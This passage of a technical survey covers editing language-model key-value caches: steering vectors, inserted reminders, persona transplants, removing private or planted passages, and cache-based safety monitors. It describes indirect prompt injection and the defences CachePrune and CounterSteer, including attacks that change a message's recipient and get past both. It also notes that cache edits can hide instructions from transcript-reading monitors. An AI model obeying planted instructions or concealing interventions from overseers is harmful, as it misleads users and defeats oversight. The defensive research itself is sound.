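The previous section discussed swapping in caches that some version of a model had computed from real text. An operator can also write new content into a cache to make a model reason at greater length, change its style or adopt a personality. Loos and Eberle trace the idea to Dathathri and colleagues, who adjusted past keys and values by gradient descent in 2020. More recent methods avoid this optimisation and add a steering vector to existing entries or insert extra ones. The natural comparison is with a sentence in the prompt, which also influences later tokens only through its cache entries.

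### Adding a vector to one cached token

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, wanted small models to reason step by step without being told to. They start from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same example questions, followed by the same new question. The examples in the positive prompt include reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, while those in the negative prompt give only the answers. The model processes both, and the researchers save the key and value of the last prompt token at every layer. They then average the differences over 100 to 400 pairs:

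S_K = mean(K⁺ − K⁻) and S_V = mean(V⁺ − V⁻)

To steer a new request, the model runs prefill as usual. The software then edits a single token's entry at every layer, and decoding continues without further intervention:

K* = K + c_K S_K and V* = V + c_V S_V

The strengths c_K and c_V come from a small search for each model and task.

Belitsky and colleagues normally edit the cache entry of the last token in the assistant header. On its own, this edit would come too late to affect the first word of the answer, so they append a neutral token, such as a line break, which attends to the edited entry and produces that word. They found that steering usually worked best when they edited the same kind of token that the vectors came from. This fits the earlier evidence that template tokens carry much of a fine-tuned model's behaviour.

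In practice this method mostly edits values, because the published settings use a key strength of 0 for nearly every model and task. If a later token attends to the edited position with weight w in some head, that head's output changes by w c_V S_V. With a weight of 0.1 and a common strength of 6, the change is 0.6 S_V. A residual steering vector reaches every steered token at full strength, whereas this edit reaches a token only to the extent that it attends to the edited position. The edit's effect could therefore fade in a long conversation, but the experiments covered only single answers.

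The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the tests. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and PIQA has questions about everyday physical situations. The prompt was "Let's think step by step".

| Model and task | Unsteered | Prompt | Residual steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 74.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
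| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PIQA | 69.4 | 76.9 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 18.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 77.9 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 78.5 |

Across six models and four tasks, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of 24 comparisons, while residual steering did so in 19 and the prompt in 13. When the models sampled tokens at random instead of always picking the most probable one, cache steering did so in only 14.

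Many of the gains from cache steering are no larger than the variation between its own settings. Llama-3.2-1B scored 53.7% on ARC-Challenge without steering and 55.0% with it. When only the number of prompt pairs changed, the steered score ranged from 53.1% to 55.7%, and using three examples per prompt instead of one lowered it from 55.8% to 52.4%. These differences exceed the 1.3-point gain, though Belitsky and colleagues interpret the narrow range of scores as robustness. They also tuned the number of pairs and examples for cache steering but fixed both for residual steering, which favours cache steering in the comparison.

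Steering has a much clearer effect on how models write. It increased the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 156 to 297 tokens, compared with 175 when the model was prompted instead. The longer reasoning sometimes led a model to a wrong answer. Asked how the windshield wiper helped people, an unsteered model correctly chose safer driving in bad weather. The steered model reasoned about drivers having to stop and start their engines, then chose the answer that wipers kept people from driving too fast.

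The results on Llama-3.1-70B are stronger. Steering raised its accuracy on a subset of the MATH benchmark from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, steering and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.4% to about 45%, and using both raised it to 48.0%.

Vectors written to the cache can also steer a model toward a particular style of reasoning. In a model with 360 million parameters, 90% to 95% of answers followed the intended structure when the style was numbered steps, causal chains or analogies, but only 15% did when it was a less common format that labels each premise in brackets.

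Cache steering adds almost no delay. On one H100 processor, generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without it, compared with 15 for residual steering. Adding one vector to the residual stream requires very little arithmetic, so most of the extra time probably comes from the software that intercepts the model's computation at every step.

### Why values tolerate arithmetic better than keys

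Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, tried to make models write more defensive code, which checks its inputs and handles errors. The steering vectors came from 30 pairs of careful and sloppy code examples with the same structure and variable names. Adding these vectors to both keys and values at a strength of 1 left only 27% of the outputs coherent. Changing only the values worked much better.

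Pustovit attributes this to RoPE, which rotates keys according to position but not values. Suppose a difference d comes from keys at position i and therefore carries the rotation Rᵢ. If the software adds it to a key at position p, the result is

Rₚ k + Rᵢ d = Rₚ (k + Rᵢ₋ₚ d).

The difference between keys acts as if rotated by i − p steps. For a pair of components that rotates by one radian per token, an offset of three tokens nearly reverses the difference's direction. A difference between values keeps its direction wherever the software adds it.

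The same problem probably affects the key vectors of Belitsky and colleagues. Their positive prompts are longer than their negative ones, so the keys they subtract come from different positions and have different rotations. That could explain why their search nearly always settled on a key strength of 0, although a strength of 0.3 gave the best result in one test.

Undoing the rotation before the arithmetic and reapplying it afterwards should remove this error, but Pustovit did not try it. Deng and colleagues found that small errors in keys can redirect attention even when the positions are correct, so keys might still be harder to edit.

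Pustovit gave models 15 programming tasks and scored their code from 0 to 9 by counting defensive patterns. Editing cached values at the best strength for each model (2.0 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B) raised Qwen's average score from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama's from 1.47 to 2.47. Putting the guidance in the prompt as text raised Qwen's score to 3.67 and Llama's to 3.80, so the edit achieved about 43% of the prompt's gain in both models. At a strength of 3.0, only 20% of Qwen's programs were valid code, while all of Llama's were.

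Editing only the middle third of the layers worked nearly as well as editing all of them. In Qwen it scored 1.93, the same as editing all the layers, compared with 1.20 for the first third and 0.67 for the last. In Llama it scored 2.27, achieving 80% of the gain from editing all the layers, and neither of the other thirds improved on the unsteered model. Pustovit does not explain why, but Li's measurements suggest one reason. In these two models, the answer at the final token was settled well before the top layers, so changing values in the last third may come too late to have much effect.

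The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few tasks. In a separate experiment that combined two styles, the same strengths gave scores of only 1.27 for Qwen and 1.87 for Llama on defensive code.

Steering can also interfere with facts in the cache. Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B the passages needed for 200 HotpotQA questions and steered it towards formal writing. At a strength of 2.0, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 40.5%. At 0.7, accuracy was 73.0% and a formality score rose from 0.20 to 0.24. Putting both the passages and a style instruction in the prompt as text did better on both measures, with 77.5% accuracy and a formality score of 0.26.

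### Inserting a reminder that is not in the transcript

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds entries to the cache instead of changing existing ones. The method runs a short text, such as a description of a warm and caring assistant, through the model in advance and stores its keys and values at a few layers (five of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B). An automatic procedure selects the layers and attention heads whose queries best match the text, and only those heads can attend to it. The keys are stored without positional rotation and compared with unrotated queries, so the text always appears to be at distance zero, however long the conversation becomes.

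In ordinary attention, a few extra entries would have to compete with every token of the conversation. Memory Inception instead calculates one overall score for the reminder:

b = log((1/M) Σ exp(sₘ)) + c

Here M is the number of entries in the reminder, sₘ is the attention score of entry m, and c is an adjustable gain. The conversation gets the same kind of score, and a softmax over the two scores determines how much the reminder and the conversation each contribute to the head's output.

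Dividing by M makes a large difference. If a reminder of 10 entries competes with a conversation of 10,000 tokens and all attention scores are equal, ordinary attention gives the reminder 0.1% of the weight. The new rule gives it half when the gain is zero. The software for Qwen3 goes further and fixes the conversation's score at 0, so the reminder's share no longer depends directly on the length of the conversation. This stops a long conversation from overwhelming the reminder, but also lets the reminder take up attention when it is irrelevant.

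The table compares the method with prompting and residual steering. The questionnaire score is the change in the intended personality trait, on a five-point scale, minus the average change in the other four traits. In the style-change test, the desired style changes partway through a conversation, and the score is the rating for the new style minus the rating for the old one.

| Test | Prompt | Residual steering | Memory Inception |
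|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Personality questionnaire, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Style change, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
| Style change, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |
| University physics, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.4% | not tested | 76.9% |
| Applied mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.3% | not tested | 63.8% |

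On the larger gpt-oss-120b, prompting beat Memory Inception on the questionnaire by 0.340 to 0.202, with a heavier penalty for changes in other traits.

The style-change result for Qwen3, which looks like Memory Inception's clearest win over prompting, comes from an uneven comparison. Liu and colleagues could update the reminder when the style changed, while the prompt kept its original instruction. In a side test, they added new instruction text to the prompt when the style changed. The updated prompt scored higher than Memory Inception in 12 of 18 combinations of style change and conversation length, and a judge model rated its replies as better in all 18.

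Results on long contexts depended on the model. Liu and colleagues put up to 24,000 tokens of text in the opposite style before a conversation, then rated from 1 to 10 how well the intended style persisted. For an anxious style on Qwen3, Memory Inception scored 6.27 at the longest setting and the prompt scored 4.88, but the overall quality of its replies was lower (7.35 compared with 8.77). For a dismissive style on Llama, the prompt scored 8.45 and Memory Inception 3.92.

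A reminder entry in Qwen3 takes 10 KiB, compared with 96 KiB for a prompt token, because it is stored at only five layers. This saves memory by a factor of 9.6 per entry. Liu and colleagues estimate savings of up to 118 times, but that would require the prompt to contain about 12 times as many tokens as the reminder has entries. On a set of mathematics problems, the model generated 51.4 tokens per second with the reminder and 46.4 with a prompt. The whole run took 16.4 hours with the reminder and only 13.3 with the prompt, because the prompted model wrote shorter answers.

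### Transplanting a persona

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, asked which layers of the cache carry a persona. They used a system prompt to make Llama-3.1-8B play a terse emergency nurse, then asked it why a sourdough starter had died. In a separate run, the model played Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp, and answered the same question. They saved the cache from Priya's run and copied parts of it into the nurse's run after every generated token. This repeated copying is closer to patching than to the one-time edits described above.

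They tried 13 configurations, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens each. To detect the new persona, they counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "I'm so sorry". They also divided the number of distinct words by the total, because a low ratio indicates repetition.

| Cache layers taken from Priya's run | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Distinct words / all words |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
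| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| 9–12 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 13–16 | 5.6 | 0.84 |
| 17–20 | 6.2 | 0.77 |
| 9–20, mixed half and half with the nurse's | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| 9–20, one quarter Priya's | 0.6 | 0.85 |

The other four configurations shuffled or shifted the nurse's own entries and produced almost none of Priya's phrases.

Only the middle-layer replacement transferred the persona without much repetition. Replacing every layer made the model use Priya's phrases more often than it did in an ordinary run with her prompt. In a longer test with three answers per condition, her phrases appeared in the first 40 words at a rate of 28.3 per 100 words with the full replacement, 16.7 with the middle-layer replacement and 17.5 in the ordinary run. Pustovit also found the middle layers most effective in Llama-3.1-8B, using a different kind of edit and a different behaviour,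 which makes the result more credible.

Priya's cache contains both the words she wrote and the effects of her system prompt, so the imported words alone might have caused the change. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both caches processed the same generated tokens and only the system prompts differed. They measured whether the residual stream at layer 28 was closer to its average for the nurse or for Priya, with positive scores meaning closer to Priya. Replacing the middle layers gave a score of 3.60 in the control and 3.83 in the original experiment, so the shift does not come only from the imported words.

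When every layer of the cache comes from a run with Priya's prompt and the tokens are identical, the model should behave just as it does with that prompt, by the equivalence argument given earlier. In the control, however, the ratio of distinct words was only 0.57, and Priya's phrases appeared 3.3 times per 100 words. A mismatch in positions between the two system prompts could cause this. Sun and colleagues did not determine what causes the repetition, so some of it may come from the procedure rather than from the layers replaced.

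The experiment covers one model, one question and one pair of personas, which the researchers chose because they were unusually far apart. Counting phrases is also a weak test for the Priya persona. Many of her phrases are hesitations and apologies, so text that is breaking down can look more like her. Sun and colleagues do not claim to have controlled the persona and rely mainly on the internal measurements.

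### Residual steering also leaves traces in the cache

Steering the residual stream also changes the cache. If software adds a vector at layer 15, the token's keys and values in all the layers above include the vector's effect. Later tokens read those entries while receiving the same vector again, and the entries stay in the cache unchanged after the steering stops. According to Sun and colleagues, Kang and colleagues identified this "K/V-cache contamination" in 2026 as a cause of failure in multi-turn conversations and proposed a gated intervention on attention instead.

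Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested steering over 20 turns with a persistent cache. They steered Qwen3-8B towards concepts such as islands or the texture of materials, in 30 conversations per method. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard method, adds a mean-difference vector. Their own method, CCS, filters out directions, such as topic or length, that also vary among examples of other concepts, then adds the remaining vector in the same way. Representation engineering (RepE) adds a vector derived differently. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model rated as expressing the concept, as fluent, and as both, averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

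| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| RepE | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |

With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but the prompt gradually lost its influence. CAA continued to influence the content but made the model repeat itself. CCS also wrote steered states into the cache, yet its replies were still usable after 20 turns, so contamination does not always ruin a conversation, and how much damage it does depends largely on the vector.

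The experiment does not show how much of CAA's decline comes from the cache, because repetitive text in a conversation makes further repetition more likely even if the model recomputes every cache entry without steering. A researcher could separate the effect of the text from that of the steered cache by recomputing the cache for the ten-turn transcript without steering, then comparing how the conversation continues from the original and recomputed caches.

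### Does repeated steering build up?

Belitsky and colleagues argue that the effects of residual steering compound. Each added vector affects the layers above it and the tokens after it, and those tokens receive further additions, so a small change can grow until the text breaks down. They present this as an intuition and do not measure it.

Sun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from experiments at layers 24 and 28. They compared the push that the software gave to one token with what they call the model's response:

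push = h(t, after) − h(t, before)

response = h(t + 1, before) − h(t, after)

Here h(t) is the residual vector of token t at the steered layer, before or after the software adds the steering vector. In three of the four setups, the response was 98% to 100% as large as the push and pointed almost directly away from the target persona. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model cancels each push before the next one, so the pushes cannot accumulate.

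The transformer's design makes this result almost inevitable. Token t + 1 has its own residual stream, and until it reaches the steered layer, it reads only cache entries computed from states below the point of steering. Those entries don't contain the push given to token t, so the push can affect the measurement only by changing which token comes next. Suppose one component of the vector is 5 before a push of 20 and 25 after it. If the same component is naturally 6 for the next token, the response is −19, although nothing has cancelled the push. The researchers' own check supports this explanation, because the ratio stayed near 1 even when the model could not attend to any text it had generated.

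Any accumulation would happen in the layers above, where the cached entries do include earlier pushes, but Sun and colleagues did not measure it there. Their results are therefore compatible with the argument of Belitsky and colleagues, as are the 20-turn conversations, though the conversations do not prove it. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, a constant push at layer 28 did produce fluent text in the style of three target personas, but doubling the push led to endless repetition.

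The effects of cache steering can compound too. A later token reads an edited value in one layer, carries the change up its residual stream and reads another edited value in the next layer. It then writes the combined effect into its own cache entries. Belitsky and colleagues say that editing all layers is safe because stored entries do not pass through the network again, but that does not prevent compounding through later tokens. An edit that is too strong can also cause repetition. In their tests of reasoning styles, half of the answers that should have described a strategy repeated the word "Strategy" in a loop.

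### When a cache edit beats a sentence in the prompt

For most purposes, adding a sentence to the prompt is a better choice than writing to the cache. It had more than twice the effect of value steering on defensive code, and in the style-change test an updated prompt usually worked better than an updated reminder. A prompt sentence also works on other models and doesn't require a search for a safe steering strength.

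Software can store the cache of a fixed prompt and reuse it, which weakens the argument that cache edits save computation. In his main experiment, Pustovit computed the cache of a passage in advance, and the model gave the same answers to all 700 questions as when it read the passage as text. A stored prompt still takes up memory at every layer, so inserting a reminder at only a few layers could be worthwhile for a service that keeps many long instructions in memory at once.

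Editing the cache is easier to justify when examples convey the desired behaviour better than an instruction does. The best evidence for this is the gain on MATH with Llama-3.1-70B, since telling the model to think step by step made it perform worse. Edits and prompts can also work together, as they did on GPQA Diamond.

Writing to the cache might also help in long conversations, where the influence of a system prompt can fade. However, the strongest 20-turn result comes from residual steering rather than from writing to the cache, and Memory Inception was more persistent than a prompt on Qwen3 but not on Llama. Neither study compared its method with the obvious alternative of repeating the instruction every few turns. Li's experiments with appended corrections suggest that repeating the instruction would often work.

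These experiments measured reasoning, coding style and personality, but none tested whether an edit weakens a model's refusals. An operator would need to check this for each vector and strength. Cache edits are also harder to audit than written instructions, because a reviewer or monitor that reads only the transcript would see the changed behaviour but not the edit that caused it. Liu and colleagues warn that their method could hide instructions from users, and recommend disclosure, restricted access and a log of every intervention.

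## Removing a passage the model has already read

An operator may find out after prefill that the context contains an outdated fact, someone's private details, or an instruction that an outsider planted in a document. Processing the prompt again without that passage can be slow, so the operator may want to hide or delete only the passage's own cache entries instead.

Suppose passage A reads "Dr Okafor lands at nine", passage B reads "The meeting starts an hour after she lands", and a question then asks when the meeting starts. When processing the question, the model can attend to A's cache entries and work out the answer. It can also attend to B's entries, which it computed with A in context and which may already contain "ten". If only A's entries are deleted, the model may still get the answer from B's.

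### Hiding, weakening and deleting entries

The usual way to hide a passage is to mask its positions, which sets their attention weights to zero. Adding ln λ to the passage's attention scores, with λ between 0 and 1, weakens it instead. This multiplies its weights by λ before the softmax rescales all weights to sum to one.

Unlike a masked token, a token whose key is set to zero still receives some attention, because its score becomes 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. In the earlier example with two tokens, a zero key lowered the second token's weight only from 3/4 to 1/2. Setting a token's value to zero removes its content, but the token still uses up attention.

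Deleting A's entries has the same effect on later tokens as masking those entries, and it also frees memory. If the tokens after A then move up to fill the gap, their keys need rotating to match their new positions. Apart from this rotation, none of these edits changes B's entries. In hybrid models such as Qwen3.8-27B, the edits also leave the recurrent state unchanged, and that state already contains information from A.

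### What survives in later entries

Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (*KV-Repurpose*, 2026) came across this residue while building software that caches documents separately and reuses them in new prompts. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b process a sentence giving the user's name, followed by a document, and stored only the document's segment of the cache. They then reused that segment in a new prompt, which did not contain the name, and asked the model for it. For 35 of 100 common surnames, the model produced the right name in at least one of three attempts. When they filled the cache without the opening sentence, it never produced the right name, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the result.

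The rate is probably lower for ordinary documents. The prompt used to fill the cache included a request for the name right after the document, and the prompt's layout suggests that the stored segment included this request. If so, the cache entries for the request's tokens may have picked up the name because it was needed for the answer.

In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on more practical tasks. They removed a passage's entries, rotated the later keys to their new positions and left the rest of the cache unchanged. In 100 tool-use test cases, built from 40 conversations, a planted file had made Qwen3-8B choose a particular wrong tool. With the file's entries deleted, the model still chose that tool in 53 cases. When the model was instead told to disregard the file, with the cache left intact, it chose that tool in 38 cases.

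For 822 questions about long documents that contained a misleading passage, the order was reversed, and deleting the passage worked better than telling the model to ignore it. About 20% of the answers still relied on the passage after deletion, compared with 47% after the instruction alone.

The paper's most dramatic result is weaker evidence of residual influence. Two sentences in a long text gave different numbers for the same random key, and after the first sentence was erased, the model had to report only the number from the second. Deletion scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B, while recomputing all later text scored 1.00. But when Li and colleagues inspected Qwen3-8B's errors on this task, they found that it had often given the correct number along with others that matched neither sentence. Deletion had disrupted retrieval, and the deleted number was often absent from the answer.

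### Masking an outdated fact

*Positions Are Not Facts* examines what happens when an operator hides a record that a later one has replaced. In one of its histories, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. The answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" is now Pixar, but the model should still answer Dark Horse Comics when asked about the earlier records.

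The researchers built 600 such cases and compared masking the old records with deleting them and recomputing the remaining history. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question and model | Nothing hidden | Old records masked | Old records deleted, rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Current, Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2 | 63.9 | 70.6 |
| Current, Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 83.2 | 92.8 |
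| Historical, Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 33.5 |
| Historical, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.0 |
| Historical, Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 41.3 |

With the old records masked, the models still answered most historical questions correctly. Recomputing the later cache entries without those records lowered these scores by another 20 to 41 percentage points, so much of the information about the past came from the later entries. Recomputation also raised the scores on current questions, which suggests that the old information left in those entries interferes with the use of the new fact. This fits the finding in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* that conclusions can be stored in later entries than the facts they depend on.

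Recomputing a shortened text changes the positions of the later tokens as well as the contents of their cache entries, so the researchers tested the two changes separately. Recomputing the later entries at their original positions again lowered historical accuracy by 20 to 41 points. Deleting the masked entries and moving the existing later ones up changed it by at most 1.2 points. The loss therefore comes from replacing the later entries' contents.

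Whether that loss is desirable depends on why the passage is being removed. If it contains a private detail, 74% accuracy on historical questions would mean that masking had failed. If the assistant should know both the old and the new deadline, the 33.5% accuracy after recomputation is too low. An operator who needs answers about both old and new information could keep two caches. Sending historical questions to the original cache and all others to the recomputed one scored 4.5 to 6.6 points higher than the best single method, but this relied on an explicit phrase that marked the historical questions.

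#### Why a span of positions is not a fact

A record usually contains more than the value that has changed. In another test, an early record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Masking the whole first record made all eight tested models favour the new value over the old one more strongly, but six gave fewer complete answers. The Qwen3 models left out the unit or wrote only "units". Two Gemma models often gave the right quantity but then did not stop generating text. Masking only the old number left the unit visible, and every model answered all 60 questions completely.

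The six models lost 198 answers in total, and in every case the new value still had a higher logit than the old one. A recovery score based on the logit difference would have counted all 198 as successes.

Masking only the old value is not a general solution. In the 600 histories about creators and employers, the two Qwen models gave the correct current answer slightly more often with this method than with whole records masked, but Llama-3.2-3B gave it 182 fewer times out of 1,800.

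The mismatch is larger with whole revisions of a document. On 853 questions about the editing history of Wikipedia articles, Qwen3.8-27B completely answered 68.3% with every revision visible. Masking all article text before the final revision reduced this to 14.1%, but masking only the passages that later edits replaced or removed reduced it only to 66.2%. Almost all of the questions concerned past versions or changes between them, so the test strongly favours keeping old text.

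Reducing attention to old passages does not reliably solve the problem either. In a test on long conversation histories, doing this to older sessions could improve answers about updated facts, but it made some other correct answers wrong. Completely masking the same sessions lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 11.3 points in three models.

Software also has to find outdated text before it can hide it. In 14 comparisons on natural text, masks chosen by language models that looked for replaced facts did not clearly work better than random masks hiding the same share of records. Some of these detectors had made no errors on synthetic examples. Even when the labels were correct, masking whole records made the model miss some historical answers.

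### Recomputing what follows

To remove passage A's influence from later text B, the model has to process B again without A. *SAFE-KV* (Zhang, 2026) explains why a partial repair can fail in the reverse case, where influence is missing and has to be added. When software caches several documents separately and joins them in one prompt, each document's entries lack the influence of the documents before it. If only one document is corrected, the entries of every later document still lack its influence. A repair is complete, or causally closed, only if it includes everything after the first corrected document.

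On 100 questions that required facts from several documents, Qwen2.5-7B's answers with joined caches matched its answers with a full prefill 35% of the time. Correcting one selected document raised this to 38%, correcting it and the next three raised it to 79%, and correcting everything from that document onwards raised it to 97%. In this test, Zhang copied the corrected entries from a full prefill, so the smaller corrections failed even though the entries they inserted were exact.

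In a synthetic test where the document containing the answer came first, correcting only that document's cache entries left agreement at 42%, the same as with no repair. Only the fixed instructions came before that document, so its entries were already correct. All the errors were in the later documents, and correcting those as well raised agreement to 100%.

When passage A is deleted, the cache for everything before it is still exact. Reusing that part and recomputing everything after A therefore gives the same cache as a fresh prefill of the shortened prompt, apart from rounding. This is not guaranteed for the joined documents, because the part of the cache that the repair keeps may be wrong.

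Recomputing only some of the text after a deleted passage can leave part of the passage's influence in place. Li and colleagues recomputed the first 15% of the text after the deleted passage. On three sets of document questions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63–79% with deletion alone to 79–91%. But in the tool-use test, Qwen3-8B still chose the planted tool in 44 of 100 cases. Mao and colleagues found that recomputing the 32 tokens after an edit could restore the right answer, but only when the text that depended on the edit was close by, and an operator rarely knows where that text is.

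### Replacing the passage with learned entries

*KVEraser* mainly proposes leaving B's entries unchanged and replacing A's entries with new ones that counteract B's. A LoRA adapter processes A with access to the preceding cache and produces a key and a value at every layer for each of A's positions. The model then answers with its ordinary weights. The replacement is the same length as A, so no later token has to move.

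Li and colleagues train the adapter on prompts for which they know how the model would answer without the passage, and adjust it until the model gives the same answer using the edited cache. After training, the new entries supply roughly the difference between what later tokens would have contributed without the passage and what they contribute now.

This worked far better than deletion. In the test with two numbers, it matched recomputation at nearly every length up to 32,000 tokens. On the document questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 89.5% and 94.2%. In the tool-use test, Qwen3-8B chose the planted tool in 14 of 100 cases.

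The method suppresses the passage's effect on behaviour, but traces of the passage remain in B's entries. The tests use question types similar to those in training, so they do not rule out that a different kind of question could bring back a private detail. Li and colleagues also assume that something else has already located the passage, and they test only one continuous passage per prompt.

### Stopping a planted instruction from taking effect

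Instructions hidden in retrieved text, an attack called indirect prompt injection, present a different problem because the operator usually wants the model to keep using the rest of the document. Masking the whole document would stop the attack but also remove the information the user asked for.

*CachePrune: Teaching LLMs what not to follow via KV-cache editing* (2026) therefore removes parts of the entries instead of whole positions. It uses feature attribution to estimate how much each component of the document's cached keys and values contributes to the model's preference for carrying out the planted instruction over the user's request. This estimate needs only a few example prompts. CachePrune then suppresses the components that contribute most, so that the model can still use the document as data when processing later tokens but is less likely to treat it as a command. The method needs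 no retraining and no extra model call when the model answers.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, pursues the same aim in the residual stream. He compares cases in which a model follows an embedded instruction with cases in which it does not, and takes the mean difference d at selected layers. A direction qualifies only if subtracting it makes the model follow such instructions less often, and in most cases he could also confirm that adding it has the opposite effect. During prefill, the software changes the residual vector h of every token in a tool's output:

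u = h − ασd and h′ = ‖h‖ u / ‖u‖

Here σ is the usual spread of the vectors along d, and α sets the strength of the edit. The second step restores the vector's original length. The edit applies to all tool output, so it doesn't need a detector to recognise attacks, but it also alters harmless documents.

Russinovich compared the two defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools whose results may contain planted instructions. Because CachePrune has no public implementation, he wrote his own and checked it in the original paper's setting. In the table, ordinary tasks are those without an attack, and their completion rate is relative to the undefended model's.

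| Test | No defence | CachePrune | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, gpt-oss-20b | 48.3% | 21.6% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| Successful attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer blocked many more attacks than CachePrune, with about the same loss in ordinary tasks completed. On Llama, the attack rates were nearly equal. The undefended Llama completed only about 15 of the 56 ordinary tasks, so CachePrune's loss there is about three tasks.

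The comparison does not establish that the residual stream is the better place to intervene. CounterSteer, like other residual steering, also changes the cache, and both methods' edits reach later tokens only through the document's keys and values. The methods also differ in how they choose what to suppress and how strongly they suppress it, and the developer of one method ran the comparison.

Both defences act while the model is reading the document, so later text never attends to the document's unaltered entries. This avoids the problem of B's contaminated entries. An operator who discovers the instruction later does not have this advantage.

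Neither defence reliably stopped attacks that changed only a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a message, without changing the model's choice of tool. In a search over many wordings, at least one attack of this kind succeeded in 17 of 18 test cases against CachePrune and in 13 against CounterSteer. The average success rate per attempt was 60.4% against CachePrune and 30.3% against CounterSteer, compared with 70.8% without a defence. Russinovich found that probes could detect the model's decision to comply only as it wrote the detail, not when it read the retrieved text. If the decision forms that late, editing the document's cache entries is less likely to prevent it.

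### Cost and certainty

The cost of exact removal depends on how much text follows the passage. If a model computes L new tokens after p cached ones, each attention head makes

Lp + L(L + 1)/2

comparisons between queries and keys. Take a passage of 100 tokens that starts after 1,900 others and has 30,000 tokens after it. Computing 100 replacement entries takes about 195,000 comparisons per head, while recomputing the later text takes 507 million. Measured differences are much smaller because both methods also have to process the question and write an answer. On long documents, exact recomputation took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as *KVEraser*, and in the tool-use test 10.7 times as long.

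| Method | New computation over the context | What remains of the passage in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Masking or deletion | None, apart from rotating keys if tokens move | Everything that later tokens absorbed |
| Learned replacement | As many tokens as the passage has, plus training in advance | The same traces, with their effect reduced on tested kinds of question |
| Recomputing part of the later text | The chosen part | Traces in every entry left alone, and some in the recomputed ones |
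| Recomputing all later text | Everything after the passage | Nothing |
| Fresh prefill | The whole shortened prompt | Nothing |

Selective recomputation can be slower than a full prefill if it re-encodes too much of the context. In Zhang's measurements, this was usually true of the repairs that preserved most answers. A repair was typically faster only with 67 documents, where it took 175 milliseconds instead of 199 but preserved just 44% of the full prefill's answers. Zhang's rule was to use a repair only if it was both faster and faithful, which meant using a full prefill for all five workloads.

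Masking also adds time. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, detecting one update and answering ten requests took 0.47 to 1.87 seconds longer in total than leaving the cache alone. Detection took 0.61 to 0.69 seconds, and most of the remaining variation came from changes in answer length.

For private data, only the last two methods in the table guarantee removal, and only from the cache. If the model has already written a reply that mentions the detail, the operator has to remove or rewrite that reply too, because recomputation will process it again with the rest of the conversation. For planted instructions, checking a document as soon as it arrives takes the least work, because deleting its entries is exact if the model hasn't yet processed anything after it.

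## Reading the cache to monitor a running model

To stop a planted instruction or a harmful answer in time, a monitor has to detect it while the model is still reading or writing, and it has to use little enough compute to run on every request. The key-value cache might help with both, because the model already fills it as it reads and writes.

### Three designs

The monitor that adds the least computation is a probe on internal states the model already computes. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes an open version adapted to 29 models. At every token, a small classifier takes the residual vectors from a few layers and scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer so far, and the risk that the answer contains invented facts. In Ant Group's tests, the probe slowed serving by less than 0.5%.

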